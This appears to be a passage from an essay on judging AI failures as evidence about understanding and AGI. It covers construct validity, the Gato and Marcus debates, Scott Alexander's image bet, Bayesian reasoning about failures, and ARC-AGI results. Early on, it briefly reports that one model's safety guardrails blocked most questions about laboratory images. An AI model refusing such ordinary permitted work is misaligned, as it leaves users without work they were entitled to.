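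These effects can be large. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 161 questions about laboratory images such as gels and plasmid maps. Claude Opus 5 answered 24.4% correctly when it could only look at the image, and 65.8% when it could also write code to crop, enlarge and measure it. The model evidently had much of the biological knowledge but couldn't apply it by looking alone. But GLM-4.6V's score fell from 10.8% to 7.0% when it had tools. Claude Fable 5 received no score because its safety guardrails blocked most of the questions, and counting those refusals as wrong answers would have measured the guardrails rather than the model's understanding.

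*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) holds that a failure shows a missing ability only if no equally good explanation is consistent with the model having it. A determined defender can nearly always think of some explanation, so a good one should also predict the result of another test. In one dispute, language models solved letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" but did worse when the alphabet was shuffled. Critics inferred that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the shuffled version required counting positions, which the models did badly. That explanation predicts that the models will recover if the tester numbers the letters for them, so it is wrong if they still fail.

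*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) makes a stronger objection. People struggle more as sentences become more deeply nested because their working memory is limited, but the paper finds no reason to think that more time or memory would change how current language models handle such sentences. The models' failures therefore can't be excused in the same way. Extra computation does help on some other tasks, as the example of the jars shows, so testers need to check for each task whether limited resources explain the failure.

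The human side of the comparison also needs checking. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks why researchers should ignore slips by people but count those by models. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging machines against an inflated picture of human ability. VIALS kept only questions on which experts agreed, either independently or after discussion, so its answer key reflects experts at their best and doesn't show how often one biologist in a hurry would be right.

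How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test, a point that *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes about failures in general. A scientist may care that π0.5 could identify the right bottle if asked, but someone who wants the bottle fetched needs the robot to use that ability when controlling its arm.

### What a test of "cup" should measure

A test has construct validity if it measures what its name implies. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of construct validity. On the causal account, the ability must exist and must cause the differences in scores. On the inferential account, the evidence must support the conclusions people draw from the scores. The third account defines an ability by its expected relations to particular tasks and to other abilities, which together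 form a "nomological network". Freiesleben asks researchers to set out this network before they write the test, and favours the third account because it doesn't require proof that a model literally contains an ability such as reasoning.

For the claim that a model "understands the concept of a cup", the network would start with the abilities listed earlier, such as recognising odd cups and rejecting lookalikes. It might also include these expectations:

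- The model can predict that a full cup will spill if someone turns it over.
- It chooses a cup over a fork for carrying water.
- Its score doesn't depend much on whether the questions are multiple-choice.

A test that only asks for the names of cups in photographs covers a small part of this. Psychologists call that fault construct underrepresentation.

Correlations across models can also reveal that a test measures skill at its format more than understanding of its subject. Suppose 30 models take a yes-or-no test about cups. Their scores correlate at 0.9 with their scores on a yes-or-no test about umbrellas, but only at 0.3 with their scores on a test in which they choose a cup to carry water. The first test seems to measure skill at yes-or-no questions more than anything specific to cups.

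Real benchmarks show signs of this problem. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 of them and found that model rankings agreed as closely between benchmarks for different abilities as between benchmarks for the same ability. This may mean that stronger models are better at most things, since different abilities correlate in people too. But in some cases, benchmarks with a similar format agreed more closely than benchmarks for the same ability, which is harder to explain that way. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a review of 445 language model benchmarks found that more than half had a contested definition of what they were meant to measure, or none, and nearly half offered no evidence or argument for their validity.

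The network for "cup" comes from human abilities, and a captioning model has no arm to hold anything with. A tester can partly avoid this difficulty by making a narrower claim, such as "recognises cups in photographs". Whether a model without an arm could fully understand cups is a philosophical question.

### Positions on machine understanding

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, described a field split almost evenly. In a survey of 480 language researchers that year, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense. Supporters pointed to fluent conversation and high benchmark scores. Opponents replied that models learn the form of language without the experiences it describes, as when a model uses the word "tickle" without ever having felt a tickle.

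In Mitchell and Krakauer's account, human understanding rests on concepts, which are mental models of how things work that let people predict, generalise and imagine alternatives. They left open whether it is a category mistake to talk of understanding in these systems, whether the systems form such concepts without physical experience, and whether very large numbers of correlations can serve the same purpose without concepts. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that the two sides often disagree less about the evidence than about what would count as understanding. Since 2022, three broad answers to the question of what counts have had strong defenders.

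**Behaviour is enough.** *Is the Pope Catholic?* (2023) adopts a standard based on the Turing test, in which a system understands if its responses are indistinguishable from a person's. Its main reason is practical: researchers can't measure understanding without an observable definition. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) also requires suitable explanations. By a behavioural standard, Gato partly understood the baseball photograph, because it identified the sport but not who was present. π0.5 looked almost perfect until the items changed places, so a behavioural test has to include cases where a shortcut would fail.

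Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, object that different processes can produce the same behaviour. Pigeons trained to pick out photographs containing people could also do so with new photographs, but this doesn't show that they could reason flexibly about people. Further tests would expose the difference, as a defender of the behavioural view can point out, but nobody can run every test, and knowing the process helps to predict which untested cases will fail.

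In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) look for concepts in the form of features, which are directions in a network's internal activity. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge should respond to many descriptions and pictures of the bridge, respond most strongly to that bridge, and affect what the model does. Researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that met all three conditions. When they set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz add that such features exist alongside crude shortcuts, so a model can have a concept and still not use it.

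For Gato, a researcher could check whether a feature for "batter" responds to the image or only after the model has written "pitcher". For π0.5, the state-replacement experiments have shown that the internal state affects where the arm goes, but not that the policy represents the named item separately from the movement it learned. This approach could explain failures that behaviour alone leaves ambiguous. However, Freiesleben notes that most mechanisms found so far are for narrow things such as places, objects and addition. Millière and Rathkopf also caution that a feature found in a network may contribute little to the network's behaviour, which is why the third check is essential.

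**Bodily experience is needed.** *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) accepts that models understand language abstractly, but argues that they miss deeper meanings because they have never been thirsty or sat down after a long walk. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) extends the argument to robots, whose concepts of "cup" and "gently" still come largely from web text and images, with movement added afterwards. People's concepts develop through movement and sensation from the start.

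Others accept part of this argument. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues that words must connect to things in the world, but that this doesn't require a body. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that today's multimodal and robotic systems still lack direct engagement with the world. It also reports contrary evidence that a matching scene helped models predict a word more than word statistics could explain.

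Neither failure gives much support to the bodily view. Noticing that a photograph contains no batter doesn't seem to require a body, and Gato had far more robot data than most captioning models. π0.5 had learned from demonstrations with an arm, yet it completed fewer changed tasks than MotorMind, which used a general-purpose model with no such demonstrations. A defender can fairly reply that a child gets far more bodily experience than a few hundred demonstrations provide. A better test would compare otherwise identical models, trained with and without touch data, on something people learn by touch, such as how hard they can squeeze a full paper cup.

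### Solving a task once and every time

A model may also fail a task in one run and solve it in the next. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave models the VIALS questions three times each, with tools for running code and inspecting images. Two of the models solved about the same number of questions at least once but differed greatly in consistency:

| | At least once | All three times | Once or twice |
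|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | about 75% | 45% | about 30% |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 75% | 63% | about 12% |

If every question had the same chance of success in every run, a model that solved 75% of questions at least once in three runs would solve 37% in a single run and only 5% in all three (0.37³). The actual figures are far higher, so both models evidently had many questions they could solve reliably and others they seldom or never could. Kimi K3.1 Pro also had a large group of questions in between.

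Those in-between questions could reflect lucky guesses or occasional slips. A model with a 20% chance of guessing an answer will get it right at least once in three runs 49% of the time, but all three times less than 1% of the time. A model that knows the answer but slips in one run out of ten will get all three right only 73% of the time. Counting the best of three runs can therefore overstate what a model knows by rewarding guesses, while requiring all three to be right can understate it because of slips. A tester could distinguish guesses from slips by running the in-between questions ten more times and checking whether successes or failures are rarer.

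Artificial Analysis ranks models by the stricter score because scientists can't rely on an answer that changes between runs. The looser score also matters when judging a model's competence, as long as the model is unlikely to have guessed correctly.

Even perfect consistency doesn't show that a model used the right evidence, because a shortcut can give the right answer every time. Mitchell and Krakauer describe how BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance on a test of arguments. Researchers then found that words such as "not" helped predict the correct option. When they removed those cues, BERT did no better than guessing.

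One VIALS question shows how easily a model could reach the right answer by an unsound method. The model must give the molecular weight of a faint protein spot on a gel, where height in the image indicates weight. The correct range is 40 to 50 kilodaltons. Grok 4.7 viewed the image 20 times and answered 50 to 70, apparently because it measured the position of the spot's printed label, at about 53, instead of the spot itself, at about 49. If the label had been printed slightly lower, the same mistake would have produced the right answer. A tester can check for this by moving the label but not the spot.

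## How failures are weighed in arguments about AGI

Within days of Gato's release in May 2022, commentators used its mistakes as evidence about AGI. A column in The Next Web, a technology news site, compared Gato to a games console that stores 600 games, rather than one game that people can play in 600 ways. Nando de Freitas, one of Gato's developers, replied on Twitter, "The Game is Over!" and said that everything now depended on scale.

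### The argument over Gato

De Freitas wrote only a few sentences, which amount to this argument:

1. Large networks already create and manipulate symbols, so they need no separate machinery for it.
2. The remaining problems are problems of scale: bigger, safer and more efficient models, better memory, more kinds of input and new kinds of data.
3. Solving those problems will deliver AGI.

"Scale" here includes better memory and new kinds of data as well as size. Those categories could cover almost any advance in machine learning, which makes the conclusion easier to defend but harder to test.

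Marcus answered with Gato's captions and with the image generator DALL-E 2, which had trouble drawing a red cube on top of a blue one:

1. These systems make errors that people don't routinely make.
2. Critics described the same kinds of error in 1988, and the errors have survived enormous growth in models and training data.
3. The likeliest explanation is that the approach lacks something, which cognitive science might supply.

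Marcus wrote that the errors revealed something "deeply amiss", but accepted that scaling might still work. His argument depends mostly on the claim that the errors persist. A handful of examples can show that one kind of error still happens, but not whether it has become much rarer.

Murray Shanahan, also at DeepMind, made the more modest claim that he saw very little in Gato to suggest that scale alone would produce human-level generalisation, and Marcus quoted him with approval. Gato's results support this, since the model needed fine-tuning on held-out tasks and pretraining didn't help with *Boxing*. But Shanahan and de Freitas could both be right, because results from a small model can't establish what a much larger one would do.

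### Four claims that a failure may count against

The columnist at The Next Web concluded from the same systems that AGI was decades away, or perhaps centuries. Marcus added that nobody could trust Gato with critical tasks. Between them, the critics were disputing four claims, each of which needs different evidence:

| Claim | Failures that count against it | Failures that say little about it |
|---|---|---|
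| This model is general | Repeated failures on ordinary tasks that are new to the model, after checks for other causes | One odd output, or a fault in the test |
| This method can reach AGI | Failures that stay as common when models get larger and have better training | The failures of one small model |
| AGI is near | Failures that have become rarer only slowly, or not at all | A list of current failures with no earlier results to compare |
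| This model is safe to rely on | Frequent or costly failures in the intended use, whatever the cause | Failures on tasks that nobody will give it |

The CLIP models' trouble with spatial relations is a good example of evidence against a method. It persisted in larger models but almost disappeared in vision-language models with different training, so it counted against CLIP's way of learning from web captions but not against neural networks in general.

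Reliability is the hardest of the four to establish. A model that makes no mistakes in 300 trials could still fail up to about 1% of the time, at the usual 95% confidence level. That failure rate may be acceptable for captioning holiday photographs, but not for reading medicine labels to someone who can't see them.

### Does each generation fix the last one's blunders?

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *My Bet*, described a cycle in which a company releases a model, a critic finds simple tasks it fails, a bigger model does those tasks, and the critic finds new ones. Alexander took nine prompts Marcus had used against GPT-2 and gave them to a newer version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right. He also tried similar prompts, in case OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's examples.

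Alexander accepted that this didn't refute Marcus. Engineers could fix every published complaint about ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, without bringing it any closer to human intelligence. He made a better argument, about size, in a second post. GPT-2 had about a billion weights and GPT-3 about 100 billion, while the brain might have the equivalent of 100 trillion, an estimate he called irresponsible. If a network a thousand times smaller than the brain reasons noticeably better than one 100,000 times smaller, the larger network's remaining errors are weak evidence that the improvement will stop.

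Alexander also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. This was only one child, but if a five-year-old has the model of the world that Marcus thought GPT-3 lacked, then GPT-3's similar score isn't good evidence that it lacks one.

### The bet on five pictures

A reader called Vitor thought that image generators would need something close to human-level intelligence to follow complicated descriptions, and bet Alexander $100. The bet covered five prompts, including "a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick". In June 2025, the best image generator would make ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten pictures was right in every detail.

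Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives the results over the three years:

| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 | Professional data labellers |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Professional data labellers |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander |

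The writer Gwern, the judge named in the bet's terms, agreed that Alexander had won. The intermediate scores are less certain. Alexander had claimed three passes for Imagen in September 2022, and *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* counted four passes for Imagen 3 instead of three.

The rule was lenient. A model that gets each prompt right in only 10% of its pictures has a 65% chance of producing at least one correct picture in ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰). It would then have about a 77% chance of passing at least three of the five prompts, which was enough to win. This didn't affect the final result, since GPT-4o got all five right at the first attempt.

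In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet but denied that AI had mastered compositionality, the ability to build a whole from parts in a stated arrangement. The five prompts had been public for three years, so developers might have trained on them. When he asked GPT-4o for a new scene with five characters, including a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, the model failed four times in a row.

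Contamination is a reasonable worry, but Marcus's new scene was also harder, because it had more characters and some of them contradicted strong expectations, like the altered animals that misled vision-language models when they counted legs. GPT-4o succeeded with another of his new prompts, which was about as complicated as those in the bet: a scientist at a nightclub, holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it. It failed when Alexander asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key. A limit on how many details the model can handle explains these few results better than memorised prompts do. A proper test would compare the old prompts with new ones that have the same number of objects and relations.

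### Fair probes and moved goalposts

Critics who keep finding new failures may be doing good science or may be refusing to admit defeat. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued about this in June 2022, in an exchange that Aaronson published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*

Pinker separated two questions: whether the human mind works like GPT-3, and whether enlarging such models is a good way to build AI. On the first, he thought it was proper to try new tests on the model, since researchers normally design sharper ones as they learn more. He also had evidence that didn't depend on the model's mistakes, which was that GPT-3 had trained on half a trillion words, equivalent to about 10,000 years of continuous speech, whereas children speak fairly well after three years.

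Pinker considered "general intelligence" meaningless. He defined intelligence as using information to reach a goal in an environment, so there would be as many intelligences as goals and environments. Aaronson replied by imagining an AI that said whatever Einstein would say but thought a thousand times faster. He argued that nearly everyone would call it superintelligent, so whether anyone could build it was a question for engineers. Pinker answered that Einstein's brilliance had not extended to quantum physics or world politics, and that thinking faster wouldn't change this.

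Aaronson's example shows that people can recognise an extreme case without a definition. Pinker's objection is more useful for testing, because someone who claims that a model is general should be able to say which tasks the claim covers.

Pinker's defence of new probes doesn't cover a critic who says a task requires real understanding, then drops the requirement once a model does it. Naming the test in advance prevents this. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who described proving the hypothesis as the challenge people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. A week before the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026, forecasters still didn't expect a proof until 2035.

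*On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (Häggström, 2026) reports that a fellow researcher responded within a week that no AI had ever thought of a question as good as Riemann's. Häggström considers this a frantic moving of goalposts. That criticism is fair if the researcher had previously treated such a proof as the test of creativity. If not, it is reasonable to test whether AI can ask good questions, since that is a different ability from answering them.

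### How much one failure proves

A worked example with invented numbers makes these disputes easier to judge. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a model has or lacks the concept "inside". A model without the concept fails a certain item 90% of the time. A model with it still fails 30% of the time, because the picture is small or the question is badly worded. Bayes' rule gives

odds after = odds before × P(failure | no concept) / P(failure | concept)

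The ratio is 0.90 / 0.30 = 3, so one failure raises the probability of a missing concept from 50% to 75%. The tester could enlarge the picture, reword the question and check that people find the item easy. If these controls cut the probability that a model with the concept fails anyway from 30% to 5%, the ratio becomes 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, and one failure raises the probability of a missing concept from 50% to 95%.

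A pass must also count as evidence that the model has the concept. Without the controls, a model passes 70% of the time if it has the concept and 10% if it lacks it, so a pass is 7 times as likely from a model that has it. With the controls, a pass is 9.5 times as likely. A critic who would have counted the failure but dismisses the pass is changing the standard after seeing the result.

Publishing only striking failures can make them useless as evidence about whether a model has a concept. Suppose someone tries 20 prompts and publishes the worst result. With good controls, a model that has the concept fails on 5% of prompts, so it has a 64% chance of failing at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). A model without the concept is almost certain to fail at least once, which makes it only about 1.6 times as likely to produce a publishable failure, compared with 18 times on a single prompt. Without the controls,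 both kinds of model will almost certainly fail at least once, so the published failure is no evidence about the concept. It still shows that the failure can happen, which matters to anyone relying on the model.

Reporting every attempt, not only the failures, would show how common the failures are. Eighteen failures in 20 attempts would be overwhelming evidence, provided they don't share a cause such as one misleading word. Marcus reported that he found half a dozen failures in GPT-4o in less than an hour. The time gives some idea of how often the model fails, which the pictures alone don't, but the number of prompts he tried would have been more informative.

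Each likelihood ratio also applies to only one claim. Gato's mistakes may be decent evidence that Gato lacked some concepts, but they are very weak evidence about whether scale can lead to AGI, because both sides would have expected a model with 1.2 billion weights to make mistakes. If the mistakes were 99% likely on Marcus's view and 95% likely on de Freitas's, the ratio would be 1.04. Checking whether such errors become rarer in larger models is a much better test, because the two sides predict different results.

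### ARC-AGI and the speed of learning

François Chollet proposed a formal yardstick in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A program may play chess well because it is intelligent or because it has practised for millions of games, so Chollet measured how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In a much simplified form, for tasks on which the system reaches the required skill,

intelligence ≈ average of [difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)]

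The ARC-AGI tests apply this idea to puzzles that need little prior knowledge. ARC-AGI-2 uses coloured grids like those in ConceptARC. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The foundation that runs the tests defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose rapidly during 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one designed for OpenAI's models. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% in the OpenAI set-up, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The winning entry in the ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 91.25%, up from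 24.03% a year earlier, and took the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

The gap between Astra's two scores comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI had found the same problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and described it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol completed all six levels when it could keep its reasoning.

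Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objected to treating 99.9% as the model's own result. The figure describes the model together with its software, but that software only preserved the model's own reasoning, and human players remember their earlier thoughts without help. Some of the earlier failures therefore reflected the test conditions more than an inability to learn. ARC Prize defends the standard harness because the harness treats every company's models alike and because a future AGI should be able to cope with it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, which seems the right solution.

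There are other reasons for caution:

- **Human baseline.** People can solve every game, but this doesn't mean that a typical person solves them all. As the forum user brianpeiris describes the selection, ten people tried each game, and it qualified if at least two of them finished it.
- **Earlier experience.** Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. That counts only experience within the game, and leaves out pretraining and any practice on similar games, which Chollet's formula would include.
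- **Specialised engineering.** Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles with a program that contains no neural network. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reached 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 with an open model, and credits many design and training choices together.

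ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The results are still strong evidence against the view that current models can't learn unfamiliar rules quickly. They are much weaker evidence about whether a model will describe a photograph correctly or pick up the right bottle.

### Ten abilities and a total

Hendrycks and colleagues took a broader approach in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their test covers ten abilities taken from a leading theory of human intelligence, each worth 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57.

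The visual component covers perceiving images, generating them, reasoning about them and searching them for paths or patterns. GPT-4 scored 0 out of 10 on this component and GPT-5 scored 4. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026.

A profile of ten scores is more informative than a single benchmark, but the total can mislead. A model with full marks on nine abilities and none on vision would score 90 out of 100, although it couldn't caption a photograph. The equal weights are also a choice that doesn't follow from the definition. And because the list doesn't include the ability to control a body, a robot policy that always reached for the wrong object would lose no points for it.

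OpenAI uses another definition, based on economically valuable work. An EconoTimes article from October 2026 points out that Astra's puzzle scores don't show whether it meets that standard. People may therefore disagree about whether a model is AGI even if they agree about everything it can and can't do.

### Where Marcus stands now

In late 2026, Marcus took a narrower position than he had on Gato. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which he described as very tentative, he wrote that Astra looked impressive and that he felt vindicated because it built symbolic models of the games. Astra's notes recorded objects, rules and plans in a compact code of its own. He thought the key question was how robust this ability was, and he expected Astra to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

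The notes support Marcus's long-standing view that symbols are useful for reasoning. They also fit de Freitas's claim that large networks can create and manipulate symbols themselves, since Astra devised its notation while playing. To tell whether OpenAI had to add symbolic machinery by hand, outsiders would need to know how the system works, and Marcus complained that they don't.

*Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) calls the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but gives two reasons why it didn't amount to AGI. Alpöge had guided the work for months. The work also relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, and on a huge library of formal mathematics, and few other fields have comparable resources.

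The second reason is stronger, because success where software can check every step is limited evidence about medicine, business or robotics. The need for an expert guide is a weaker objection. Hardly any human could have proved the Riemann hypothesis alone either, and an AI that couldn't do so could still match people across most intellectual tasks. The rest of Marcus's case is largely about reliability, and the proof has little bearing on that.

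### The record of forecasts

Past failures have been a poor guide to how soon AI would improve. Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had expected models to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

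Experts in AI testing made similar mistakes. ARC Prize expected people to keep learning games in fewer actions than AI, but Astra's results proved this wrong within six months of the test's launch.

Forecasters have also expected too much. In Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), the community forecast was 90%, but no model won that year. Alexander had declared victory almost three years early. Some tests that people named in advance are still unbeaten. In late 2024, Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage bet on ten tasks, and as of September 2026 Marcus knew of no AI that had done any of them.

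Todd's review covers only 18 months and includes measures such as revenue and benchmark scores, so it can't settle when AGI will arrive. The researcher Ege Erdil, who still expects a longer wait, gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation in a debate the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Someone could accept every result from Astra and Alpöge and still share Erdil's view if they expected AI to improve much more slowly at physical work and other hard-to-check tasks than at mathematics.
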